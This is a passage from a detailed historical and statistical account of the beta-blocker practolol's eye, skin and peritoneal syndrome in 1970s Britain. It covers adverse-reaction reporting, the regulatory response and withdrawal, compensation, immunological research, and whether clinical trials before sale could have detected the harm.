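Someone has to enter the illness on each Yellow Card under a heading, and in early 1974 there was no heading for practolol's syndrome. A card describing a scaly rash and gritty eyes would have added one each to the totals for rashes and eye complaints. Doctors reported many rashes for all sorts of drugs, so the rash entry would hardly have stood out.

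The November 1978 totals count each type of illness separately, so they don't show how many patients had both eye and skin problems. Besides the figures in the table, Moyle listed 589 references to other illnesses, which makes nearly 3,500 references for 2,185 patients. The eye and skin figures add up to about 200 more than the number of patients, so at least that many must have had both. The true overlap may have been much larger.

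To look for unusual patterns, the Committee's staff often calculated each type of reaction as a share of all the reports for a drug, according to Kubota. For example, if eye complaints made up a far larger share for practolol than for propranolol, that would be worth investigating. The method works best when the headings match the disease. If staff divide ten cases of the same eye damage among conjunctivitis, dry eye and corneal ulcer, each heading has a smaller share of the reports.

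Practolol's oculomucocutaneous syndrome now has its own "preferred term" in MedDRA, the dictionary of standard medical terms that regulators and companies in many countries use to code reports. In *Comprehensive analysis of cefuroxime-associated adverse events*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) searched 20 years of Japanese reports for reactions to cefuroxime, an antibiotic. They found 60 reports containing 132 events, three of which were coded as oculomucocutaneous syndrome.

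There were only three such events for cefuroxime, but because the reports used a common term for the syndrome, Li and colleagues could compare how often it appeared for cefuroxime and for other drugs. They calculated a reporting odds ratio, which divides the odds that an event reported for cefuroxime is this syndrome by the same odds for all other drugs. The odds for cefuroxime were 3 to 129, and the ratio was 28, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 89. This implies that the term accounted for only about one in every 1,200 events reported for other drugs.

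Even so, these three patients probably did not have the illness Wright described. All the events reported for cefuroxime began within 30 days of treatment, whereas practolol's effects usually took many months. Li and colleagues note that the syndrome resembles Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a fast, dangerous reaction in which the skin and moist membranes peel, and some of the three may have had that or something like it. They recommend further investigation and do not claim to have shown that cefuroxime was the cause.

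*Active surveillance of visual impairment due to adverse drug reactions* notes that the Yellow Card database classifies eye reactions by the condition of the eye, not by the effect on sight. Researchers can therefore count reports of corneal damage, but they cannot use the database to estimate how many people have lost vision because of a drug.

### The warnings and the withdrawal

Tierney and Morris went through the official steps in their August 1976 debate:

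- **June 1974:** Wright's letter appears and the Committee becomes aware of the eye and skin disorders.
- **12 July 1974:** ICI writes to doctors and pharmacists. It recommends that patients with these conditions stop taking practolol immediately, and asks for reports of further cases.
- **9 October 1974:** ICI sends a second warning.
- **21 December 1974:** *The Lancet* publishes the paper on sclerosing peritonitis.
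- **January 1975:** The Committee sends its own warning to all doctors and advises them to observe patients on practolol carefully.
- **18 April 1975:** ICI sends a third warning, mainly about peritonitis.
- **30 July 1975:** ICI, in consultation with the Committee, decides to end sales through retail pharmacies.
- **1 October 1975:** Practolol is now restricted to short-term use in hospitals.

Other sources give later dates for practolol's withdrawal. Mann dates its withdrawal from clinical use in Britain to December 1975, but Owen was still describing its use in hospitals in April 1976. In 1978 Moyle told MPs that the tablets had left the market in 1976, according to two answers in Hansard, although his 1976 answer had dated the restriction to hospitals to October 1975. The earlier answers are more detailed and were given closer to the events, so most likely ICI and the Committee made the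 decision in July 1975 and it took effect by 1 October.

The 1976 date may refer to leftover tablets. A constituent told Tierney that he had taken practolol until June 1976, mostly on repeat prescriptions that he ordered by telephone without seeing a doctor. His pharmacist had questioned the prescription for months, but the supply ended only when the pharmacy ran out. Morris said he was surprised that a retail pharmacy still had the drug and promised an urgent investigation. If the constituent's account is right, he was still getting practolol about eight months after it was supposed to be available only in hospitals.

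### Was the regulator too slow?

In *Testing times* (2006), John Abraham and Courtney Davis, sociologists at the University of Sussex, compared Britain with the United States and described a British culture of "reluctant regulation". In their view, British regulators trusted the claimed benefits of new drugs and wanted to protect the industry. They knowingly allowed drugs of uncertain safety on to the market, were unwilling to initiate warnings, and wanted certainty before they would withdraw a product. Abraham and Davis also argue that conflicts with industry interests prevented the system from reforming properly after practolol.

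Morris's defence was that an infrequent and unexpected reaction could take a long time to recognise, and that finding such reactions before sale would require trials in many thousands of patients. He said those trials would be expensive and would keep useful drugs from people who needed them. In 1979, Vaughan defended the handling of the warnings, saying that the Committee had agreed to let ICI write first and had sent its own letter once the reports increased in number and severity.

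The best argument against ordering an immediate stop to practolol treatment was that doing so might kill patients who had no sign of the syndrome. Cardiologists had advised the Committee that taking heart patients off the drug suddenly could be hazardous. Practolol also suited some people with asthma or bronchitis who could not take the earlier beta-blocker.

The dates support the officials on the first warning. ICI's letter went out about five weeks after Wright's letter appeared, which is quick given how few reports there were. The later steps are harder to defend. The Committee received hundreds of reports in 1974 but did not write to doctors itself until January 1975, and practolol stayed in ordinary pharmacies for another nine months. The danger of sudden withdrawal is a good reason to take existing patients off practolol gradually, but it does not explain why doctors could still start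 new patients on it, when many of those patients could have taken propranolol or oxprenolol instead.

The delay therefore fits Abraham and Davis's account, but it does not establish the motive. The regulators might have wanted to protect ICI, or they might have taken the cardiologists' advice too broadly, and we cannot tell which from their public statements. Abraham and Davis later found another cause of delay when they studied the antidepressant nomifensine. In *Discovery and Management of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2010), they argue that reports of its harmful effects were spread among different institutions and countries, so it took longer to put them together and recognise the harm. Something similar happened with practolol, since the specialists took their suspicions to ICI and the journals as well as the Committee.

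MPs repeatedly asked for an independent inquiry, and governments of both parties refused. Moyle pointed out in 1977 that the Medicines Commission, the Committee and a panel of experts were already examining the affair. In 1979 Jack Ashley, an MP, asked what the government was doing to encourage community health councils, local bodies that represented patients, to look for people who had been harmed. Vaughan replied that identifying and reporting reactions was mainly a job for the patient's own doctor, which meant relying on the doctors who had missed the link to practolol.

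### Compensation

David Ennals, the Secretary of State, explained in Hansard (1976) that patients could get damages from a company only if they could prove negligence. ICI denied that it was liable, but in 1975 it set up a voluntary scheme for people with permanent injuries from practolol. By July 1980 it had received more than 2,600 claims. According to Vaughan's 1981 answer in Hansard, about 1,300 claimants had accepted payments and ICI had rejected over 1,000 claims because the medical evidence did not show permanent injury due to the drug. Some of the rejected claimants may still have been harmed by practolol, because a severe rash that later cleared would not have qualified.

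An MP asked in 1981 for an independent tribunal to re-examine claimants' records. Vaughan replied that the compensation scheme was wholly outside government control (Hansard, 1981). Such schemes were unusual, and the only other one a minister could name was for thalidomide (Hansard, 1982). When Ashley later asked how much ICI had paid for each type of injury, the government replied that the department had no record of the details and could not release what ICI had told it in confidence during negotiations over drug prices (Hansard, 1988).

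## Animal and immunological studies

By 1975 doctors had good evidence that practolol caused the syndrome, but they did not know how. Researchers looked for anything unusual in the patients' blood and for an animal that would develop the same illness. With such an animal, they could have watched the damage develop and tested related drugs for the same danger.

### Animal tests before sale

Companies gave their animal results to the Committee on Safety of Drugs in confidence, so ICI's usual practice is the best guide to how it tested practolol. Edward Paget, ICI's head of toxicology when it was developing pronethalol, insisted on dosing animals seven days a week and started two-year cancer studies as soon as a drug entered clinical development. This programme was demanding for the early 1960s, and it was how ICI found the pronethalol tumours, which grew in the thymus, a gland in the chest.

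The animal test results for practolol probably looked unremarkable. British regulators in the 1970s tended to reject a drug for almost any serious toxicity in animals, although they suspected that this kept some useful medicines from patients, because a drug can be toxic to one species and harmless to another. Scarred eyes or blocked bowels in a group of rats would presumably have ended practolol's development.

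If ICI put practolol through the same two-year studies as pronethalol, the length of the tests was not the main problem. Most of the Danish patients took practolol for 10 to 26 months before their symptoms began, and a two-year study in principle covers most of that range.

### The search for an animal model

Once the syndrome was known, researchers ran extensive toxicity studies to try to reproduce it, but by 1979 they had not found any species that developed it.

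One possible reason was that animals break practolol down differently from people. The body converts many drugs into other compounds, called metabolites. If a metabolite caused the harm, an animal that did not make it would stay well. Researchers therefore gave practolol by mouth to six small species at 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. That would be 7,000 milligrams for a 70-kilogram person, while many patients took about 400 milligrams a day.

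The researchers labelled the drug with radioactive carbon, either in its central ring or in its acetyl group, a small fragment attached to the ring through a nitrogen atom. They then measured the radioactivity in the animals' urine and breath. If the body cuts off the acetyl group, its carbon can leave in the breath while the ring leaves in the urine, so comparing the two labels shows how often this happens.

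Rats, guinea pigs and rabbits removed the acetyl group from about 5 per cent of the practolol dose, and mice from 8 to 14 per cent. In these four species, unchanged practolol made up between half and nine-tenths of the radioactivity in the urine. People also pass most of the drug unchanged. Marmosets, by contrast, removed the acetyl group from about 57 per cent of the dose. Hamsters mainly attached an extra oxygen-containing group to the ring, and only 35 per cent of the radioactivity in their urine was unchanged practolol.

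The failed toxicity studies covered both animals that handle practolol much as people do and animals that turn far more of it into metabolites, and neither kind fell ill. It is therefore unlikely that the animals stayed well simply because they metabolised too little of the drug. A metabolite could still be the cause, because a very reactive one might bind to the body's proteins and never reach the urine.

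The other likely reason is that something about certain patients made them susceptible. Laboratory animals of one strain are genetically very similar, so if twenty are not susceptible, another two hundred probably won't be either.

### A drug that becomes an allergen

The explanation that attracted most attention in the 1970s combined a reactive metabolite with an unusual immune response. Practolol molecules are too small to provoke the immune system by themselves, but the liver or another tissue might convert a little of the drug into a product that bonds permanently to proteins. The immune system may then treat the altered proteins as foreign. In some people it would respond with antibodies, which are proteins that stick to a particular target, or with white blood cells, and damage the eyes, skin and peritoneum. Immunologists call the small attached molecule a hapten. Penicillin causes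 allergy in much the same way, although it can bond to proteins without the body changing it first.

Two observations in patients fitted the idea that the syndrome was an immune reaction. The Danish patients' skin trouble had usually taken many months to appear, but it returned within three days when they took practolol again. An immune system usually responds faster to a substance it has responded to before, whereas a poison that builds up slowly should take a long time to build up again. A survey by ICI also found no link between the reaction and the dose, the dosing schedule or the total amount of practolol a patient had taken.

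ICI's finding is weaker support than it looks, because the survey covered only reports of people who had fallen ill. Finding out whether a higher dose raises the risk also requires knowing the doses taken by people who stayed well.

A hamster study directly supported the chemical part of the hypothesis. Orton, Lowery and Lindup (1977), in *Irreversible protein binding of [14C]-practolol metabolite(s) to hamster liver microsomes*, used fragments of liver-cell membrane that carry many of the enzymes that break down drugs. In this type of experiment, researchers mix the fragments with a radioactive drug, wash away anything loosely attached, and measure what remains on the protein. The result shows that hamster liver can turn practolol into something that bonds to protein.

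Hamsters did not develop the syndrome, so binding in the liver is not enough to cause it. In patients, the damage was mostly in other organs. The experiment did not show whether the same product forms in people, or whether it reaches the conjunctiva or the peritoneum.

### Antibodies in the patients' blood

Immunologists had been testing patients' blood since the first eye cases. *Untoward effects associated with practolol* (Amos, Brigden and McKerron, 1975) appeared in the same issue of the *British Medical Journal* as Wright's description of the syndrome. The researchers put serum, the liquid part of blood, from patients with eye damage on skin tissue from another species. They then added a fluorescent substance that attaches to human antibodies, so that any antibody stuck to the tissue would glow under the microscope. The patients' serum contained an antibody that attached in the spaces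 between the skin cells.

That pattern is typical of pemphigus, a disease in which antibodies loosen the bonds between skin cells so that the skin blisters. If practolol patients had the same antibody, it would very likely have caused their damage. Amos and colleagues therefore tested both antibodies on separated skin cells, and only the pemphigus antibody bound to them. The practolol antibody probably had a different target, and what doctors knew about pemphigus could not be applied to the new disease.

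Other patients had autoantibodies, which are antibodies against parts of the body's own cells. Felix and his fellow dermatologists had found them in several patients with rashes, along with antibody deposits where the outer layer of the skin meets the layer beneath. The deposits show immune activity in the damaged skin, but similar deposits occur in lupus, which some of these patients seemed to have.

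In *Practolol-induced autoantibodies and their relation to oculo-cutaneous complications*, Jachuck, Stephenson and colleagues (1977) compared 51 people taking practolol for heart disease with 204 people with heart disease who had never taken it, to see whether the drug was responsible for the autoantibodies. They looked for antinuclear factor, the antibody against cell nuclei that Raftery and Denman's patients had. It was present in 24 per cent of the women and 16 per cent of the men on practolol, compared with 5 per cent of the women and 4 per cent of the men in the other group.

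Doctors had chosen who received practolol, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but a gap this wide is hard to attribute to chance. About a fifth of the practolol patients had the antibody, probably far more than developed the syndrome, so a positive test would have been a poor way to identify the patients at risk.

P. O. Behan, a neurologist in Glasgow, and his colleagues had reached a similar result in 1976. They found autoantibodies in patients with the syndrome, but also in long-term users who had no adverse reaction.

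### White blood cells

As well as making antibodies, the immune system can attack tissue directly with lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. Behan guided a student's project to test these cells. Menzies (1980), in *Lymphocyte Function in Patients with Certain Neurological Diseases*, studied 15 people with skin reactions, with or without eye reactions, three with sclerosing peritonitis, six men who had taken practolol for about two years without harm, and 35 healthy hospital staff. ICI's clinical research department recommended the patients.

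She added an extract of red kidney beans to blood samples. The extract stimulates lymphocytes whether or not they have been exposed to it before, and healthy lymphocytes respond by making protein. She measured the strength of the response by supplying a radioactive ingredient of protein and recording how much the cells took up over 22 hours.

Lymphocytes from both groups of injured patients responded much more weakly than those from the hospital staff. But at the most effective concentration of the extract, lymphocytes from the six men who were well also responded much more weakly than those from the staff. None of the six later developed the syndrome.

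The comparison has other problems. The staff averaged 38 years old and the patients with skin and eye reactions 61, and lymphocytes tend to respond less strongly with age. Menzies also found weak responses in people with brain tumours or chronic neurological diseases, and in all 30 people she tested who were taking epilepsy drugs. Because nearly every group of patients had weak responses, the result is little evidence of an effect particular to practolol.

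Other drugs may also have affected the results, since most of the 15 patients had switched to a different beta-blocker by the time Menzies tested them. She found that healthy lymphocytes kept in practolol for two days still responded normally to the bean extract, but propranolol and oxprenolol weakened the response. This can't explain the six men's results, because they were still on practolol. In the laboratory, the drug that caused the syndrome affected lymphocytes less than the other two did.

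The most direct test of the allergy hypothesis was to expose patients' lymphocytes to practolol, because cells sensitised to a drug often multiply when exposed to it again. When Menzies did this, the patients' cells had reacted no more after six days than cells from five healthy people. They did not react significantly to a metabolite of practolol either.

She suggested that the timing of her tests might be wrong. In another study, lymphocytes from two patients allergic to the epilepsy drug carbamazepine did not respond to it during the reaction but did months later. But 11 of her 15 patients had stopped practolol at least a month before, some of them three years before, so at least some should have been past that stage. A better defence of the hypothesis is that she may have used the wrong metabolite. ICI supplied her with practolol without its acetyl group, a fairly stable compound, while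 the hypothesis requires a short-lived product already attached to a protein.

### The antibody that nobody could find again

In *Possible Role of Antibody Specific for a Practolol Metabolite in the Pathogenesis*, Amos, Lake and Artis (1978) reported an antibody against a practolol metabolite, which would connect the drug's chemistry with the illness. They used liver enzymes to make the metabolite in the laboratory, then tested whether antibodies in patients' serum would attach to it. This was more specific evidence than antinuclear factor, which many drugs can induce.

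Other researchers then tried to use the technique to identify the metabolite, but none of the patients' serum they tested contained a measurable amount of the antibody. They tried again with members of the group that had devised the technique, and failed again. They concluded that the samples containing the antibody must have run out or spoiled during the original work. That may be right, but the results would have been the same if the original finding had been a mistake, and without the samples no one could tell which explanation was correct.

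Researchers also tried to produce the antibody by injecting rabbits and guinea pigs with proteins that carried practolol metabolites. The animals made no antibodies to the metabolites, probably because the proteins carried too few of them. The mixture had only about one metabolite molecule for every six protein molecules, while such experiments normally use at least ten for every protein molecule.

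### Cause or consequence?

By the end of the 1970s, some parts of the hypothesis had much stronger evidence than others. Studies had shown that an animal's liver could convert practolol into a product that binds to proteins, and that people taking the drug often had autoantibodies. The evidence for an antibody to the metabolite came from work that others could not repeat. The idea that an immune response to altered proteins caused the damage was an inference.

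Autoantibodies can result from damage, because injured cells release contents that the immune system does not normally encounter. Damage cannot fully explain the autoantibodies seen with practolol, since many people with no visible damage had them. Their presence in healthy users also shows that they were not sufficient to cause the disease. Practolol probably disturbed the immune system in many people, and some further step led to disease in a few. Establishing the order of events would have required blood samples from before the patients fell ill. The order is also uncertain for the weak lymphocytes, which some immunologists argued in 1976 were a result of the autoimmunity rather than its cause.

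Nobody could say why only some patients were susceptible. An obvious candidate was an inherited difference in the HLA proteins, which help lymphocytes to recognise foreign material. Dermatologists tested eight patients with practolol rashes for two HLA types that are common in psoriasis. One patient had the first type and another had the second, but eight patients are too few to establish or rule out a link. Alternatively, some people may make more of the reactive product than others, or neutralise it more slowly.

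Some researchers doubted that a metabolite was involved. The team that could not find the antibody also grew human fibroblasts, the cells that make collagen, the main protein in scar tissue. Practolol slowed their growth and collagen production, while its metabolites had no effect. The team concluded that the harm more likely came from practolol itself. This is not very convincing, because propranolol and paracetamol also slowed the cells, and neither causes the syndrome. Reduced collagen production is also an odd explanation for a disease of excessive scarring, at least without some further step.

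Another suggestion was that practolol stopped the body making mucus, which protects the eyes, nose, mouth and bowel. The thesis *The biochemical toxicology of some beta-adrenergic blocking agents* took up this idea and examined how several beta-blockers affected mucus production. The idea would help to explain dry eyes and ulcers, but not the psoriasis-like rash or the thickened peritoneum, which is not a mucous membrane.

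### Why other beta-blockers did not do it

Many patients injured by practolol later took other beta-blockers without trouble, so some property of the drug other than beta blockade probably caused the syndrome.

*Skin reactions to beta-blockers* (1975), a letter about a middle-aged woman, may describe an exception. Medical indexers filed it under psoriasis and "cross reactions", and listed the drugs as practolol, oxprenolol and propranolol. But several beta-blockers can make psoriasis worse, so her skin could have reacted to all three without her having the rest of the syndrome.

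Researchers have most suspected the nitrogen atom attached directly to practolol's ring. When the acetyl group comes off, it leaves an aromatic amine, a type of compound that the body can sometimes convert into reactive products. Propranolol, oxprenolol and ICI's later drug atenolol have no nitrogen in that position.

This account is plausible, but neither a nitrogen atom on the ring nor protein binding is enough to predict the syndrome. Acebutolol, another beta-blocker, also has a nitrogen atom on its ring. It can induce antinuclear antibodies and occasionally a lupus-like illness, but not practolol's syndrome. In 1985 researchers reported that propranolol, too, could bond to proteins in rat and human liver fragments.

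### Would today's laboratory tests flag practolol?

Drug companies now routinely look for reactive metabolites early in development. They mix a candidate drug with human liver cells or fragments and measure how much of it bonds to protein, or they add a substance that captures reactive products so chemists can identify them. The experiment by Orton and colleagues was an early version of this test.

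A screen that used hamster liver would therefore probably flag practolol. The result with human liver is less certain, because people metabolize little of the drug. In 2009 toxicologists proposed judging a drug by its protein binding and its daily dose together, since a small amount of binding matters more when a patient takes a lot of the drug. Practolol's dose would add to the concern under that approach. The patients with skin and eye reactions whom Menzies studied took an average of 1,200 milligrams a day.

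Companies are still refining these methods, mostly to predict liver damage. Amberntsson, Foster and colleagues (2025) designed a safety assessment for targeted covalent inhibitors, which are drugs designed to bond to one particular protein. It considers the reactivity of the part that forms the bond, as well as any reactive metabolites, at the concentrations the drug reaches in patients' blood. Using realistic concentrations is clearly better than a simple yes or no. But practolol is not a targeted covalent inhibitor, and its typical injuries were not in the liver, so a warning about possible liver damage would not have led anyone to examine patients' tears.

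A warning sign such as a reactive metabolite does not automatically stop a drug. Paracetamol forms one but remains among the most widely used medicines in the world, because the body neutralises the metabolite at normal doses. In a review of drug toxicity, Guengerich, a biochemist at Vanderbilt University, notes that there are several competing hypotheses for the rare reactions that affect only certain patients. Without an agreed mechanism, a company that finds some protein binding has to guess how much is unsafe.

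Tests for genetic damage would probably have been less useful. The thesis on beta-blocker toxicology reports that several of the drugs caused no significant increase in mutations in bacteria, or in a related test in mice. Such tests can detect reactive products only if those products damage DNA.

Tests on human immune cells come closer to the suspected mechanism. Researchers can expose lymphocytes from blood donors to a drug, sometimes together with its metabolites, and see whether any cells multiply. But susceptible donors are hard to find. If one person in 100 were susceptible to practolol, a panel of 20 donors would have only about an 18 per cent chance of including one. Kenna (2011) said in a presentation on drug-induced liver injury that companies can't assess, during drug discovery, the factors in individual patients that decide who will be harmed. Even a panel of affected patients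 might not have revealed the danger, since their cells did not respond to practolol when Menzies tested them.

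## Clinical trials, and whether any test before sale could have found the syndrome

Laboratory tests could not identify the people whom practolol would injure, so before 1970 the only way to find the syndrome was to give patients the drug and observe what happened. ICI's doctors gave it to about 2,100 patients and noticed very little harm.

### What ICI's trials recorded

ICI published its account of those patients in a medical journal in 1971. Skegg and Doll (1977) returned to it in *The case for recording events in clinical trials*, once the syndrome was well known. Richard Doll was the Oxford epidemiologist who had helped show that smoking causes lung cancer, and David Skegg was a lecturer in his department.

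About 900 of the 2,100 patients had taken practolol by mouth, and 223 had taken it for between six months and two years. Doctors had reported seven rashes of various types and no eye complaints. Skegg and Doll thought both counts far too low given what came later. They considered the trials as large and careful as those for most new drugs, and did not accuse ICI of hiding anything.

The absence of eye complaints would be suspicious even if practolol had been harmless. If 5 per cent of middle-aged and elderly heart patients would have had conjunctivitis, dry eyes or some other eye trouble during that time anyway, about 11 of the 223 long-term patients should have had a complaint to report. Even if the rate were 2 per cent, the chance that none of them had one would be about 1 in 90. The most likely explanation is that some patients did have sore eyes and nobody told ICI.

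Skegg and Doll described how a trial of a drug for high blood pressure can miss an unexpected harm. The doctor asks about symptoms, measures the patient's blood pressure in several postures and tests for predictable kinds of poisoning. If the patient mentions conjunctivitis, the doctor may gently suggest seeing a general practitioner. The complaint reaches the trial's coordinator only if the doctor suspects the drug. Trials therefore had the same weakness as the Yellow Card scheme, although, unlike the scheme, they had a list of patients and often a comparison group.

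Published trials also showed little sign of harm. *Controlled Trial of Oxprenolol and Practolol in Hypertension* (Leishman, Thirkettle and colleagues, 1970) reported that patients tolerated both drugs well, "without side effects". *A controlled trial of practolol in mild hypertension* (Chaput de Saintonge, Roberts and colleagues, 1974) compared practolol with a placebo in 15 patients, who took each treatment in turn for 12 weeks at a time. Ten finished, and none of the five who dropped out had serious unwanted effects. The trial was meant to measure a fall in blood pressure, and 12 weeks was ample time for that.

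D. W. Vere, who worked on that trial, wrote an article on adverse reactions two years later. Skegg and Doll cite it when noting that such reactions are often mistaken for coincidental disease.

### The international trial after heart attacks

The largest trial of practolol tested whether it could keep people alive after a heart attack. *Improvement in prognosis of myocardial infarction by long-term beta-adrenoreceptor blockade using practolol* (1975) describes the double-blind trial, which enrolled 3,038 patients at centres in several countries one to four weeks after the attack. Patients received either 200 milligrams of practolol twice a day or a placebo. The investigators planned to treat 4,000 patients for at least a year, but they stopped early because of the serious eye, skin and peritoneal reactions "reported elsewhere".

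Practolol saved lives. According to the final figures in *Reduction in mortality after myocardial infarction with long-term beta-adrenoceptor blockade* (1977), 48 of 1,520 patients on practolol died, compared with 78 of 1,533 on placebo. (These totals include 15 more patients than the first report, presumably because the investigators had since obtained some missing data.) The death rate was 3.2 per cent on practolol and 5.1 per cent on placebo, a reduction of 38 per cent, or about 19 fewer deaths for every 1,000 patients treated. Patients on practolol also had less angina and fewer heart rhythm disturbances.

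The investigators nevertheless recommended a different beta-blocker for long-term use. They thought the benefit came from blocking beta receptors, which other drugs could do without practolol's severe side effects. This was an inference in 1975, since they had tested only practolol, but it meant the trial's good result was no reason to keep prescribing the drug.

The trial's own records contained some warning, since significantly more patients on practolol than on placebo had to leave because of suspected adverse reactions. In a double-blind trial, such an excess is good evidence that the drug was causing some kind of harm. But the published summary does not separate eye and skin reactions from familiar ones, such as a slow heartbeat, so the excess does not establish that the trial had detected the syndrome. The words "reported elsewhere" suggest that the investigators learned of it from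 the clinics. The doctors running a double-blind trial also cannot see such differences until someone compares the two groups.

### How many patients, and for how long?

Some arithmetic shows when the minister Alfred Morris was right that finding such reactions before sale would take, in the words printed in Hansard, "many thousands of patients". If a drug harms a proportion *p* of the people who take it, the chance of seeing at least one case among *n* patients is

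chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If practolol harmed one patient in 1,000, a trial would need about 3,000 patients on the drug for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case. The number needed for a 95 per cent chance is roughly 3 divided by the risk. The chance of at least one case would have been 59 per cent among the 900 people who took ICI's tablets, and 20 per cent among the 223 long-term patients.

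This assumes that every patient takes the drug for long enough to fall ill. The earliest case of sclerosing peritonitis in Mann's collection of Yellow Cards began after 26 weeks, so a 12-week trial would have found no such cases, however many patients it enrolled. If the latencies followed a log-normal distribution, in which a few cases take much longer than the rest, about a fifth of the cases would have begun within two years. With an assumed lifetime risk of one in 1,000, a two-year trial would then have needed about 15,000 patients on practolol to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case.

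One case of so rare a disease might have been enough to start an investigation. For sore eyes and rashes, researchers have to compare people on the drug with similar people who are not taking it, and the difference must be too large to put down to chance. A standard approximation for the number needed in each group is

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the share of untreated patients with the complaint and *p*₂ is the share of treated patients with it. The number 7.84 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The table assumes, for illustration, that 5 per cent of untreated patients have eye trouble during the trial.

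| Extra patients with eye trouble due to the drug | Number on the drug for a 95% chance of one case | Number in each group to show a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 750,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 8,100 |
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 430 |
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 140 |

Whether a trial could have detected the harm depends a good deal on how common the milder reactions were. If practolol gave sore eyes to one extra patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 would probably include at least one such patient, but nobody could have told that patient apart from the 150 or so others with sore eyes. If it affected one in ten, a trial of fewer than 300 people would have been enough.

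The reactions seem to have been fairly common. Researchers tested the blood of 51 practolol users for autoantibodies, and about 10 per cent of these users had skin or eye complications. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 21 per cent, and the complications may not all have been severe or caused by the drug. Skegg and Doll, who had studied practolol in general practice, wrote that a study of only 71 patients could demonstrate how frequent the reactions were. The rate of Yellow Card reports was much lower, about one for every 100 patient-years, but this is weak evidence that the reactions were less common, because so many went unreported.

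### Could nobody have found it?

The claim that no test before sale could have found the syndrome combines three claims: that nobody could have predicted this particular harm, that broad tests for anything unusual would also have missed it, and that no feasible trial was large and long enough to detect it. The evidence for these claims is quite uneven.

Almost certainly, nobody could have named the harm in advance. The combination was new to medicine, and even researchers who knew about the syndrome could not establish a mechanism. Someone might have listed the lupus-like illness, but only that part, since doctors already knew that other drugs could cause one. A company that checked new heart drugs for lupus would have examined patients' skin, joints and blood, but not their tears.

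Broad tests on animals missed the syndrome, though broad tests on people might not have. Morris told MPs that an extra long-term animal study happened to be under way when the syndrome emerged. Researchers examined those animals very carefully for damage to the eyes, skin and the rest of the body, and found none. More animal testing of the same kind before 1970 would therefore not have helped.

A broad test in people was possible. Skegg and Doll proposed that doctors in trials record every adverse event, whether or not they suspected the drug, and report it to the coordinating centre, where staff would compare treated patients with controls. They thought this would require extra money and effort but need not make trials longer, and that it "might have revealed" practolol's damage to the eyes before the drug went on sale.

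They could see the point of this without hindsight about practolol. They credited the statistician David Finney, who in 1965, five years before practolol's launch, had stressed the importance of recording events, although he was writing about drugs already on the market. They also had an example from a hospital monitoring programme based in Boston. About a quarter of 105 patients given intravenous ethacrynic acid, a drug that makes the body shed water, had bled from the stomach or bowel, compared with fewer than one in 20 of the other patients. None of the doctors treating them had blamed the drug. Patients who need such injections may be sicker than others and more likely to bleed, so the comparison was weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it gave reason to suspect the drug.

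Doctors also found a difference between practolol and propranolol when they monitored patients in hospital. They attributed adverse reactions to practolol in 20 of the 198 patients taking it. Most of these reactions affected the heart, as expected with a beta-blocker, and they were about as frequent as in a similar group on propranolol. But three of the practolol patients had skin reactions that the doctors blamed on the drug, and none of the propranolol patients did. Three cases are thin evidence, but they occurred during short-term treatment and pointed to a hazard that practolol did not share with propranolol, the drug most like it.

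A blood test might have given a clearer warning. About a fifth of people on practolol had antibodies against cell nuclei, roughly four times the share among other heart patients. A trial needs only about 75 people in each group to show a difference between 20 and 5 per cent, if treatment lasts long enough. The test already existed, and it would not have been positive for every beta-blocker. *Antinuclear antibodies in patients receiving non-practolol beta-blockers* (1978) compared 767 people being treated for high blood pressure with 2,470 healthy people. It found the antibodies in 7.0 per cent of the patients and 2.4 per cent of the healthy people, and taking a beta-blocker other than practolol made no significant difference.

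Such a result would probably not have stopped practolol. In the same study, 13 per cent of patients on methyldopa, a common treatment for high blood pressure, had the antibodies, and doctors kept prescribing it. A regulator in 1970 would more likely have asked doctors to watch for lupus.

Event recording has a similar limitation, because if staff compare two groups on 100 kinds of event, about five will differ significantly by chance alone. An excess of sore eyes might have been one of several odd results. Skegg and Doll answered that even an unproven suspicion could lead to better monitoring after release, and that minor complaints can be a clue to rarer, more serious damage, as they would have been with practolol. This seems right to me for the skin and eyes, but event recording would then have given an earlier warning rather than kept the drug off the market.

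*Event recording in a clinical trial of a new medicine* (Simpson, Tiplady and Skegg, 1980) describes a later test of the method. The researchers gave 24 obese patients zimelidine or a placebo for eight weeks, then switched them to the other treatment. Every week they asked the patients about any symptoms or ailments and recorded all of them on a special form. The trial showed that researchers could collect events without elaborate procedures, but it was too small to reveal a rare harm, however carefully events were recorded. Zimelidine went on sale as an antidepressant, and its maker withdrew it in 1983 after reports linked it to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis.

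Detecting peritonitis would have taken far more patients than any company tested before sale in 1970, and the same is probably true of the severe loss of sight that affected a minority of the patients with eye disease. But a trial before sale could have detected the milder eye and skin reactions if they were anywhere near as common as 10 per cent. ICI already had 223 people who had taken practolol for at least six months. Some of them had not taken it long enough, since most of the Danish patients fell ill only after 10 months or more, and a proper comparison would have needed a similar number of controls. Another year and a few hundred more patients could have solved both problems.

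Doctors were able to run trials of that length. *Practolol in acute myocardial infarction* (Barber, Boyle and colleagues, 1976) describes a two-year double-blind trial in 484 patients with coronary heart disease, which found no significant reduction in heart attacks or sudden deaths. The international trial was larger. Yet the syndrome came to light in skin and eye clinics, which suggests that a longer trial would also have needed a better way of recording complaints.

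Morris's objection that large trials would delay a useful drug is stronger against a trial of 15,000 people than against one of 500. A delay would mainly have harmed people with asthma or bronchitis, since most other patients could have taken propranolol in the meantime.

After practolol, researchers could look for the damage directly. In one study, 29 people with high blood pressure took acebutolol for 12 months and had full eye examinations before and after. Their tear flow, if anything, increased slightly, and none of them developed the syndrome. Finding no cases among 29 people rules out only a risk above about 10 per cent. Measuring everyone's tears is still a far more sensitive test than waiting for complaints, but it became an obvious test only after somebody had identified the harm.

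### The reports of 1972 and 1973

There was another chance to find the syndrome after practolol went on sale. The early papers on rashes and a lupus-like illness, all published by May 1973, gave ICI and the Committee a reason to call in a group of long-term users and ask what other health problems they had, even though the papers did not suggest that the drug harmed the eyes.

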